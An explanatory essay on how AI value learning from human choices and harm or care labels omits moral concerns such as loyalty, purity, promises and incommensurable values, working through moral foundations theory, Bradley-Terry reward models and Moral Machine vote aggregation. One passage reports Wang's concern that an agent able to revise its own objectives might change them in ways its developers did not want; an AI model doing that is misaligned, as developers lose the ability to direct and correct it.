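# Which moral concerns are left out when AI systems learn values from human choices or from judgements of harm and care

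## The range of moral concerns and two ways machines learn values

Developers teach AI systems values largely by collecting human judgements and training a system until its behaviour fits them. Some of these judgements are bare choices between two options, while others assess whether something harms people or shows care for them. But people also judge right and wrong by loyalty, respect for authority, purity, promises made and what they owe to particular people. How much of this wider range an AI system learns depends on which judgements developers collect and how they use them in training.

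A nurse on a night ward sees a colleague of ten years give a patient twice the prescribed dose of a sleeping tablet. The patient comes to no lasting harm, but he wakes dizzy and frightened and asks what happened. A nurse moved by care would tell him at once. One moved by loyalty would keep the mistake within the team, as the colleague begs her to. One who respects the hospital's authority would follow its rules, which require her to report to the ward manager and say nothing to the patient until the manager has decided. Care, loyalty and authority are moral concerns, meaning the kinds of things people consider when judging right and wrong. If the nurse asks an AI assistant for advice, its answer will favour some of these concerns over others, whether or not anyone intended it to.

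### Moral foundations theory

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral intuitions into a small number of kinds. Haidt and Joseph proposed it in 2004 after reviewing work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*). The five original foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which some sources call sanctity. To qualify as a foundation, a concern has to come up often when people judge the conduct of third parties, trigger quick emotional reactions, occur widely across cultures, show signs of innate preparedness and fit an evolutionary account of its origin. The theory's founders never treated the list as closed, and have written that there may be 74 foundations, or 122, or only five, "but certainly more than one".

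Psychologists have since expanded the list in two ways. Some added liberty, the dislike of domination and coercion. Atari and colleagues instead split fairness into equality and proportionality. Suppose the hospital disciplined a newly hired nurse for the same dosing error last month. Someone concerned with equality would give the older colleague the same penalty, while someone concerned with proportionality may count her ten years of good work in her favour. In 19 national samples, people's scores for the two concerns correlated at only 0.21 on average, from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so how much someone cares about equality is a poor predictor of how much they care about proportionality. *All Things Being Equal*, a study of about 3,000 US adults, also found that proportionality and a concern labelled equity were distinct from the original five.

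Two lists of six therefore circulate, one with fairness and liberty, the other with equality and proportionality. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, used the latter when they had annotators label online comments for moral content, and they give each concern its typical virtues and vices:

| Concern | What the intuitions are about | Some virtues | Some vices |
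|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional damage to others | Kindness, nurturing | Meanness, abuse |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Social justice | Discrimination, prejudice |
| Proportionality | Reward in line with merit or contribution | Productiveness, deservingness | Corruption, nepotism |
| Loyalty | Cooperation within one's group, competition with others | Patriotism, self-sacrifice for the group | Abandonment, treason |
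| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities, defence of tradition | Leadership, respect for tradition | Disorderliness, resentment of hierarchy |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Sanctity, cleanliness | Grossness, sin |

Psychologists often sort these concerns into two groups. Care and fairness are individualizing concerns, which protect individual persons, while loyalty, authority and purity are binding concerns, which hold groups and traditions together. When researchers map which answers go together, the two groups form separate clusters in the US, but Iranian answers form a single dense network. Atari and colleagues conclude that the separation looks like a feature of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. Reports that an AI system neglects "the binding concerns" therefore rely on a distinction that is sharper among Americans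 than among some other people.

### Two rival maps

Some psychologists doubt that morality has several foundations and see harm done by an agent to a victim as the template for all immorality. An article in The Psychologist sets out this view. Among psychologists who think there are several kinds of moral concern, two other classifications compete with moral foundations theory.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues distinguish three ethics. The ethic of autonomy concerns individuals, their rights and their protection from harm. The ethic of community covers relationships, social obligations, duty and hierarchy. The ethic of divinity concerns the sacred and, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, the order of the natural world. In Shweder's fieldwork in India, Brahmins held it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in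 the ten days after his father's death, because such acts break rules about the pollution that death brings. An observer who considered only autonomy would find no victim and so no wrong, which is why Shweder wanted a wider frame. The three categories are still coarse. The ethic of community includes both the nurse's loyalty to her team and her respect for hospital rules, even though these would lead her to do different things.

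Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from the other end. They reason from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, and in particular from non-zero-sum games, where the parties can gain or lose together. Human life keeps throwing up a few such problems of cooperation, they argue, and people will regard the solutions as morally good everywhere. Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, names seven:

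- helping one's kin
- helping one's group
- returning favours and other forms of reciprocity
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting prior possession

Bravery and deference both settle contests without a ruinous fight, bravery by displaying strength and deference by displaying submission.

Curry and colleagues looked for moral verdicts on these seven behaviours in the ethnographic records of 60 societies. According to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, the verdict was favourable in 99.9 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence that people widely approve of the seven, but it does not show that the seven exhaust morality, since a search for named behaviours cannot find an eighth. Atari and colleagues object that the scheme leaves out purity, which matters most outside the West. The nurse's patient also fits the scheme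 awkwardly, because he is neither her kin nor a member of her team and has done her no favours. However, morality-as-cooperation gives family and property their own categories, while moral foundations theory places obedience to parents under authority and counts ownership only as a candidate foundation.

Some familiar moral concerns don't fit well in any of the three maps. None has a separate entry for promises. Suppose the nurse had promised to keep quiet before she heard what the colleague had done. One could file that under loyalty, reciprocity or duty, but she is bound because she gave her word, and she would be just as bound to a stranger who could do nothing for her in return. Honesty is in a similar position. Atari and colleagues list it, with honour, among the candidates that don't yet have a cross-culturally valid measure. Dignity is even harder to place. Staff who joke over an anaesthetised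 patient cause him no pain and contaminate nothing, yet many people would say that they wronged him. The ethic of divinity has room for ancestors and nature, but only in very broad terms. A duty to tend a grandfather's grave or to leave an old forest standing is hardly the same as a duty to avoid pollution, even where a culture joins them.

### A questionnaire and a set of scenes

These gaps carry over into the instruments that researchers first used on people and now use on AI systems. The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) has 36 items, six for each of the concerns in the table. Atari and colleagues started with 116 candidate items and narrowed them over successive rounds in 25 populations, to avoid wording that suited only one country. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). One loyalty item reads, "I think children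 should be taught to be loyal to their country."

Comparisons between countries are less reliable for purity than for the instrument's other concerns. National averages are comparable only if people with the same underlying level of concern give an item about the same rating wherever they live. The usual rule of thumb allows up to a quarter of an instrument's parameters to fail that test. For purity, almost 40 per cent of the item baselines failed, and the most problematic item was the statement that people should treat the human body like a temple. Atari and colleagues advise caution with national averages for purity, and the same caution ought to apply to comparing a model's purity score with those averages.

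The moral foundations vignettes record how people judge particular acts, whereas a questionnaire records which principles they endorse. Each vignette describes a scene in a sentence or so, and respondents imagine seeing it and rate how wrong it is from 0 to 4. In a loyalty example given by Kirgis (2025) in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The scenes cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, along with merely odd behaviour, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, for comparison. The psychologists who wrote them kept a scene only if at least 60 per cent of respondents named the intended concern as the main reason why the act was wrong. People's judgements of the scenes can differ from their questionnaire answers, since a person may call loyalty important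 and still see little wrong with the employee's joke.

Language models can take either test. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and PaLM the older 30-item questionnaire, asking each question 50 times. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave the MFQ-2 to 20 newer models. A person who answers 4 is reporting on themselves, however imperfectly, but a model's 4 is text that training has made likely. That answer may not predict what the model will advise a nurse to do.

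Both instruments also cover only a narrow range of loyalty. Three of the six MFQ-2 loyalty items are about one's country, and the others are about a sports team or one's community. The loyalty vignettes tend to describe public acts that embarrass a group in front of a rival. Neither instrument includes anything like the nurse's situation, in which a colleague of ten years asks for silence. A model could match the human average on every loyalty item without learning anything about friendship.

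### Learning from choices and learning from harm and care

Preference-based value learning infers what people value from which options they choose or rank higher. Developers might show raters two replies to the nurse, one urging her to speak to the patient and the other to go to the manager first, and record which reply each rater prefers. Any concern, including loyalty, may influence the choice, but the record does not show which concerns did. Care-focused value learning trains or filters a system using judgements about harm, safety and compassion. An annotator might mark a reply as harmful because it advises hiding an overdose, and a filter trained on such marks would block similar replies. Because annotators are asked specifically about harm, their judgements reflect loyalty only if they think of disloyalty as a harm.

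The best-known preference-based method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a base model, a language model trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and usually train it first on some example answers. The model then generates several responses to the same request, and human raters pick the one they like better. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score, which is high for the sort of response raters tended to pick. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

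Most deployed assistants mix the two kinds of learning. A developer may ask raters to prefer the less harmful response, so that one click records both a preference and a judgement of harm. Developers may also train the assistant on written principles, as Anthropic does with Constitutional AI, and add a safety filter to the finished system. As a result, when an assistant's responses leave out some moral concern, it's often hard to tell which kind of learning is responsible.

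### Three senses of omission

An AI system may omit a concern because the concern is absent from its data. This happens easily because people voice some concerns less often than others. Trager and colleagues drew half of their 16,123 comments from those with the most moral language, yet few comments in the whole set were labelled for purity, loyalty or proportionality. A system trained on such comments has few examples of these concerns to learn from, however important they are to the commenters.

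A concern can also be left out because the system's representation cannot express it. Annotators on the same project had a label called thin morality for judgements that do not clearly refer to any of the six foundations. A comment condemning a broken promise might well get that label. A classifier trained on these labels could learn that the writer disapproves of something, but it has no output for promises. Adding another million comments about broken promises would not give it one unless someone also changed the labels.

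A system may instead represent a concern but give it little weight. Kirgis found that language models rank the vignettes by foundation roughly as Americans do. The models respond to breaches of loyalty, but rate them as less serious than Americans do.

The three causes can look identical from the outside. An assistant that tells the nurse to inform the patient and never mentions her colleague may have seen too few cases of loyalty, may have learned from labels or scores in which loyalty had no place, or may have set it aside. Kirgis says that his survey cannot show where in training the low loyalty ratings arise. He also suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, the low weight would be partly a by-product of training for honesty. A follow-up question narrows the possible causes a little. If the assistant can explain what the nurse might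 owe her colleague and still advises her to disregard it, the language model at least has the concept of loyalty, although the reward model that shaped its advice may have passed on only a score.

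## How one person's choices become a reward score, and what the score cannot express

Raters only pick one option over another, so developers have to infer reward-model scores that would explain those choices. This section considers a single rater, the easiest case to follow, and the next section covers disagreement between raters.

### From a choice to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure that much later work follows. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing systems on tasks for which nobody had a good formula, such as a backflip. People watched two one-to-two-second clips of the system's behaviour and marked the one they preferred. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per pair.

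To get from such a pick to a value, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes choose something worse:

P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / [sum of exp(β × U(c′)) over all available options c′]

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, U(c) is the utility they expect from it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one interpretation of such models, in which each option has a hidden utility that the person perceives with some distortion. The assumption can apply to physical actions as well as answers to questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020)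 treats pushing a robot away or switching it off as a choice over leaving it alone.

With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The score r takes the place of utility, and the predicted chance of choosing each option depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 73% with a difference of 1, 88% with a difference of 2, and 95% with a difference of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the probability that one beats the other.

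Developers then fit the scores by adjusting a neural network, which starts out giving arbitrary scores, until the recorded picks are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty for each pick is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If the network gave the rater's choice 88%, the penalty is 0.13, and if it gave 12%, the penalty is 2.12. The last step, training the system to score highly, exaggerates the rater's tendencies. A rater may pick the kinder reply 88% of the time, but a system that simply maximises the score will produce it every time. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the language model without a separate reward model, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that it still assumes human preferences follow the same formula.

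Some researchers now use the same steps to teach ethics directly. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, annotators compare two driving sequences and pick the more ethically appropriate one. Although the instructions mention ethics, the reward model still receives only the annotators' choices.

### Two concerns that always agree

Suppose that a reward model has only two inputs, the care and the loyalty that a reply shows:

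Reward = a × care + b × loyalty

Real reward models are large networks without inputs labelled "care" and "loyalty", but a small model with those inputs shows the problem precisely. Suppose that in every training pair, one reply shows one unit more care and one unit more loyalty than the other. For example, one reply might urge a nurse to comfort a frightened patient and stand by a colleague in trouble, while the other is brusque about both. The rater picks the kinder, more loyal reply 88% of the time. If a is the weight on care and b the weight on loyalty, the two scores differ by a + b. A difference of about 2 predicts the 88% rate, so the fit gives a + b ≈ 2. Any two weights with that sum fit the data equally well.

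The nurse from the night ward asks whether to tell the patient about the overdose or keep quiet, as her colleague begs her to. The reply that favours telling the patient shows one unit more care, and the reply that favours keeping quiet shows one unit more loyalty. If a is the weight on care and b the weight on loyalty, the first reply's score minus the second's is a − b.

| Weights (a, b) | Kinder and more loyal reply wins in training | Caring reply beats loyal reply in a conflict |
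|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

A million more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of a + b more precise but would not narrow the possible values of a − b. Even the weights (3, −1), which penalise loyalty, fit the training data equally well. With those weights, the predicted chance of the person choosing the caring reply would be 98%.

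The system's advice in a conflict therefore depends on something other than the rater's values, possibly regularisation. This is a penalty on large weights that Christiano and colleagues, like many others, use to keep a network from fitting noise. A common form adds up the squares of the weights, which gives 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 2 for (1, 1), so it would favour equal weights whatever the rater thinks of loyalty.

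Asking people about cases where care and loyalty conflict would separate the two weights. If people choose the caring reply in 73% of these conflicts, a − b is about 1, and since a + b = 2, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. To look for informative questions, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) would disagree precisely where care and loyalty conflict. But the method can select only from behaviour that the system has already produced, and it made results worse on some of their tasks. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly with the number of concerns, from one pair for two concerns to 21 pairs for seven.

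The choice model also cannot separate a rater's reliability from the strength of their preference. An 88% win rate fits a rater with β = 1 and a utility gap of 2, but also a more reliable rater with β = 2 and a gap of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot even rule out that a person is anti-rational and works against their own preferences. Reversing the signs of β and of every utility leaves all the predictions unchanged. The formula also doesn't allow for a rater who is still making up their mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning, and adds a separate assumption that the person's estimates improve over time.

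### Promises and scores that add up

Better questions can find the right weights only if right weights exist, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that for many human values they do not. They criticise four assumptions, which they call preferentist. The first two are that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. The other two are that aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. Against the first two, they argue that rewards summed over time miss values that depend on the past, that a single score misses values people cannot put on one scale, and that preferences derive from reasons that a record of preferences leaves out.

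The point about the past concerns the usual form of a reward, which adds up scores for separate moments:

U(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) = R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Each s is the state of the world at one moment, and each a is the action taken in that state. Such a reward is Markovian, meaning the score for a moment depends on that moment's state and action, not on anything earlier.

Suppose a hospital visitor promises a patient on Monday that she will come back on Friday. On Friday she can sit with him or with another patient who would enjoy her company just as much. She ought to sit with the first patient because she promised; otherwise, either choice would be fine. But the ward looks the same on Friday whether or not she promised, so whatever numbers R uses, it gives each option the same score in both cases. R could award points for making the promise on Monday, but she would get those points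 even if she broke it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Another example can naturally be read as a question of fairness. A parent has one treat to give on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each of two children should get one, in either order. If a reward makes both orders best, it must score the two children equally on each day, and then giving both treats to the same child scores just as well. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in very small environments, 200 at a time, and in nearly all conditions there were some sets that no Markovian reward could express.

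The best reply is to include the history in the state. If Friday's state records the visitor's promise, R can give a visit to the first patient a higher score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this but point out that someone has to design the state carefully. Reward models for chat assistants can take in some history without special design, because they score a response y given a request x, as in the formulas of *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), and x can contain the conversation so far. The reward model can therefore use a promise that the nurse mentions in her question, but not one that she made last month and doesn't mention.

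### Utilities over whole histories

A more general defence gives up scoring separate moments and assigns a utility to each whole history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They begin with four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational preference:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
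- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third option does not change which the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences over histories obey all four, some utility function u represents them. The reward for a new event t after a history h can then be how much the event raises utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). Keeping a promise earns a reward because a history in which the promise is kept has higher utility than one in which it is broken. But calculating such a reward generally requires complete memory of the past.

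A reward that depends only on the latest event needs a fifth axiom, and anyone who cares about promises violates it. In its simplest form, the axiom says that if a fair coin decides between two histories, the person must not care which of them has an extra event placed at its start. Suppose the extra event is the visitor's promise. In one gamble, she either promises and visits or does neither. In the other, she either promises and stays away or visits without promising. Both gambles have the same chance of a promise and the same chance of a visit, so the axiom requires indifference between them. But someone who cares about promises will prefer the gamble in which she never breaks one. The general form of the axiom also lets an event reduce how much later events matter, but it does not let an event make them matter more, as a promise does for Friday's visit.

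Utilities over whole histories can therefore represent promises, fair turns and much else that depends on the past. But they reduce identifiability, the ability to work out from behaviour which utility function a person has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that the shopper values apples more. But a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to any other fits the data just as well, and it cannot predict next week's shopping. Similarly, a year of kept promises fits both a general concern for keeping promises and a taste for making precisely those visits on those days.

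Scoring whole histories also quickly becomes impractical. If ten different things can happen each day, there are ten billion possible histories after ten days, and a rater can compare only a tiny fraction of them. For many utility functions, even finding the best course of action takes too much computation. Developers therefore need a structure that captures more than single moments but doesn't allow for every possible history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest temporal logics, which are formal languages that can express rules such as "if she promises to visit, she later visits". Whoever chooses the structure decides, before the system learns anything from the rater, which features of the past can count morally.

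### Values with no common scale

Even a utility over whole histories is a single number, and it presupposes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother, and who found neither option better. If the two were equally good for him, learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought should settle the matter, but it doesn't. Philosophers use this small improvement test to show that two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such a pair a preferential gap, and cite experiments indicating that people do have incomplete preferences.

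No assignment of scores can reproduce the student's attitude. If fighting and staying get equal scores, any improvement to one makes it the better option, and if they get different scores, one is already better. The difficulty starts with the answers raters can give. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, but left those comparisons out of the database. In the standard setup that *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes, raters can only choose the first clip, choose the second or report an equal preference, so a student who cannot compare his options has to misreport his attitude.

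Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise a hard choice. This is the Identification Problem, one of two problems Wang raises for such agents. An agent that combines its objectives into one score assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate and lists every option for which any gain on one objective would mean a loss on another. But preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both appear on such a list, even though the choice between them is not hard. Options of exactly equal value can also appear together, so the list cannot distinguish them from incommensurable ones.

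According to Wang, three difficulties for alignment follow. First, if the values people want a system to respect have no precise exchange rate, developers have no correct weights to give it. Second, people may distrust a system that never finds anything hard, much as they would distrust a student who abandoned his mother without a second thought. Third, choices become unreliable evidence of values. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and deliberated their way to a preference, but the recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

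The Resolution Problem would remain even if an agent could recognise hard choices. People often settle such choices by reconsidering what they care about, and the student would have changed himself by deciding. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its own objectives in this way, and doubts that building one would be wise. Such an agent might revise its objectives in ways its developers did not want.

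Language models can readily describe the student's choice as hard, so they seem to be a counterexample. Wang answers that a language model is only playing the part of a decision-maker and has no objectives of its own at stake. This answer is weaker when the system's job is to advise. The nurse has to make her own decision, and an assistant that correctly told her the choice was hard would have helped her. Wang grants that a model could in principle learn to label such cases, but expects the training data to be poor, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty when they answer a question.

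Wang tentatively proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. This has not yet been tested. Suppose one model weights care at 1.2 and loyalty at 0.8, and another reverses those weights. If one reply offers a unit of care and the other a unit of loyalty, the models disagree about which is better. They still disagree if the caring reply improves by a tenth, so the choice passes the small improvement test. Christiano and colleagues also trained several reward models but averaged their scores, which in this example would turn a hard choice into a tie. Models may disagree because several weightings are permissible or merely because the developers collected too little data, and the proposal works only if developers know which is the reason.

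Defenders of a single score have several replies. A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. Others argue that preferential gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose the student has a place in the Free French. He might swap it for staying at home, since he prefers neither, and then swap again for a slightly worse place in the Free French, ending up with something worse than he started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, respond that he can avoid this without giving up his preferential gaps, as long as he never accepts an option he likes less than one he has already turned down. Wang accuses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues of treating incommensurability as a limit on human rationality, but this response suggests otherwise, since they deny that rationality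 requires complete preferences.

A more practical reply is that an assistant has to produce some response, even if values can't be measured on a single scale. Spizzirri (2026) agrees in *The Specification Trap* that many values are incommensurable, but concedes that systems with several separate objectives only postpone the problem until they act, when they must weigh the objectives, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are content to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Limiting single scores to such tasks seems right, but this is difficult for a general-purpose assistant because the same users ask it about groceries and about dying parents.

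### Prohibitions that no benefit outweighs

Someone with an absolute prohibition may have no difficulty comparing options. For example, a family might hold a grandfather's grave sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any amount of ordinary benefit. They would rather have a new car than no change, and would much rather have no change than see a developer dig up the grave. Their preferences are complete but violate the continuity axiom, which requires some probability at which a gamble between the car and the loss of the grave is exactly as good as no change. The family refuses the gamble if the chance of getting the car is anything below 100%, even 99.9999%. At 100% they get the car for certain, which they prefer to no change. They are never indifferent, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent their preferences.

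A large finite penalty can still have the same effect as the prohibition in a limited range of cases. Suppose the ordinary benefits never exceed 100 points and the system never faces a risk to the grave smaller than one in a thousand. A penalty of 100,000 points then leads to the same choices as an absolute prohibition. If the system later faces a risk of one in a million, the expected penalty is only a tenth of a point, and the system will accept the risk for a modest benefit.

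Choices are poor evidence of how large the penalty should be. With a difference of 10 points, the Bradley-Terry formula already predicts that the rater will protect the grave in all but about one in 22,000 comparisons. A thousand comparisons in which the rater never gives up the grave therefore fit a penalty of 10 almost as well as one of 100,000. Yet a system with a penalty of 10 will sacrifice the grave as soon as the benefits reach 11. Christiano and colleagues blur the evidence further with a sensible allowance for human error. They assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

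How serious this is depends on whether people's prohibitions are as absolute as they sound. Most people who call human life sacred still drive cars, and so accept a small risk of killing someone for convenience. They may refuse a deliberate exchange, such as selling the grave, but accept some risk of damaging it. A finite score can reflect that distinction if each option's description includes whether it involves a sale. For prohibitions that are absolute, developers would do better to add a constraint outside the score than to hope that the fitted penalty is large enough.

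### Rankings without reasons

Two raters may prefer the reply that tells the nurse to speak to the patient for different reasons. One may think that a man who asks what happened to him deserves an answer, and the other may worry that the patient will sue the hospital. If the patient could never sue, the second rater might choose differently while the first would not, but their recorded choices are identical. Spizzirri adds that a choice can also express a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to manipulate the system's later behaviour.

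Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the distinction between thick and thin concepts to describe what is lost when choices become a score. A thick concept, such as "loyal", "cruel" or "dignified", both describes and evaluates. Calling a nurse loyal praises her and also conveys something about what she did and for whom. "Preference" is thin, because it conveys only that one option came out ahead of another. They worry that a system that lacks the reason for a preference is unlikely to extend it to new cases in ways the person would endorse. The standard training target does not particularly favour reward models that recover the reason. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. It can meet that requirement using any reason that produces the order, including a mistaken one.

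A thick concept need not come from the ranking. Developers can treat it as an input to the score, like care and loyalty in the worked example, and a reward model built on a language model already encodes much about how people use the word "loyal". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that language models may approximate the meaning of many such words, but they doubt that a thick concept works like a simple feature of a text. To judge whether advice is helpful, one has to work out what the person is trying to achieve and whether the advice furthers it. Loyalty is no easier to judge, since the nurse's silence might protect a friend or only the team's reputation. A reward model may have learned to make that distinction, or it may have learned that raters like replies that speak warmly of colleagues. Where the two go together in the training pairs, developers cannot tell from the raters' picks which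 it has learned.

Spizzirri goes further and argues that no amount of behavioural data could close the gap, because facts about what people choose never establish what they ought to choose. The worked example supports only part of this argument. Comparisons in which care and loyalty conflict can show how much weight a rater gives each, and comparisons in which the patient cannot sue can distinguish respect for him from fear of a lawsuit. Neither kind of comparison can show whether the rater would endorse those weights on reflection.

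The questions developers ask also limit what raters can convey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that raters usually judge how good a response is of its kind, for instance how well it follows the user's instructions, rather than how good it is overall. A score fitted to such judgements can be an excellent guide to following instructions but a poor guide to what the assistant should do when a user asks for help breaking a promise.

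## How many people's ratings become one reward model

Developers collect picks from many raters and fit one reward model to all the picks. A concern that some raters hold strongly can drop out when developers write the questions, gather the conversations, fit a single score to conflicting picks, or choose the language model that will become the reward model.

### Questions that limit the answers

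The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In a typical dilemma, the car can hit a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a young girl, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing on a red light. The site's researchers had nearly 40 million data points when they published their results, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

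The site began as a study of how people decide. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used its data to build a system that makes the decisions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 per voter, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They describe each outcome by a list of features, such as the number of victims and their gender, age, health and species.
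2. For each voter, they fit a weight for every feature, so that the utility of an outcome is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, where each x is a feature and each w is its weight. The formula that links utilities to choices resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a bell curve.
3. They average each weight across all voters.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system applies the average weights to the available outcomes and selects the one with the highest utility.

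A concern can influence this system only through a feature. Suppose a voter believes that a father who is driving owes more to his own daughter than to strangers on the road. If no feature records who is related to whom, the model will attribute her choices to something else, such as a preference for the young or for passengers. If it attributes them to a preference for the young, her belief about fathers would lead the system to protect young strangers.

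Adding up the weights also means that one feature cannot change how much another matters. A voter may think that an adult who crosses on red has accepted the risk but that a child has not. The system can express this only if someone adds a separate feature for adults who cross on red. Noothigattu and colleagues chose a simple sum to illustrate their approach and note that more complex models could replace it. Even with a more complex model, someone would have to decide what to record about each outcome.

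Averaging then removes disagreement. If half the voters give a feature a weight of +1 and the other half −1, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared about it. The paper quotes an earlier hope that combining many people's moral views will cancel out individual mistakes. Averaging may well do so, but it handles a minority's convictions the same way as mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once one set of average weights represents all the voters, the common voting rules all accept the same outcome, so choosing a different rule at the last step would not help.

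*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* objects that such a voting system treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. The system's designers argue that ethicists have not agreed on principles that a car could follow, and that the vote would apply only when no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no legal rule could settle it. That is a fair defence of voting as a last resort, but it doesn't address the missing features. Even someone who accepts majority rule would want voters to have had a chance to vote on, for example, what fathers owe their daughters.

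### What the conversations are about

Raters who compare chatbot replies have more freedom than visitors to the Moral Machine, because they read whole texts and can respond to anything in them. But they can express a view about loyalty only if it comes up in some of the conversations. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined what such conversations contain. Five annotators read 6,501 items from a dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants, and labelled each item with the one value that seemed dominant.

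| Category | Share of items | Some of the values it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | Efficiency, fulfilling desires |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | Discernment, skill, prudence |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | Obeying the law, confidentiality, trustworthiness |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | Courtesy, modesty, patience |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | Compassion, kindness, generosity |
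| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | Health, security, order, unity |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | Fairness, autonomy, dignity |

More than two thirds of the items were mainly about finding information, such as where to get a flu vaccination or which branch of the US military is the largest. Empathy and well-being together made up about 12% of the items, so examples of care were scarce, as were examples of loyalty and purity.

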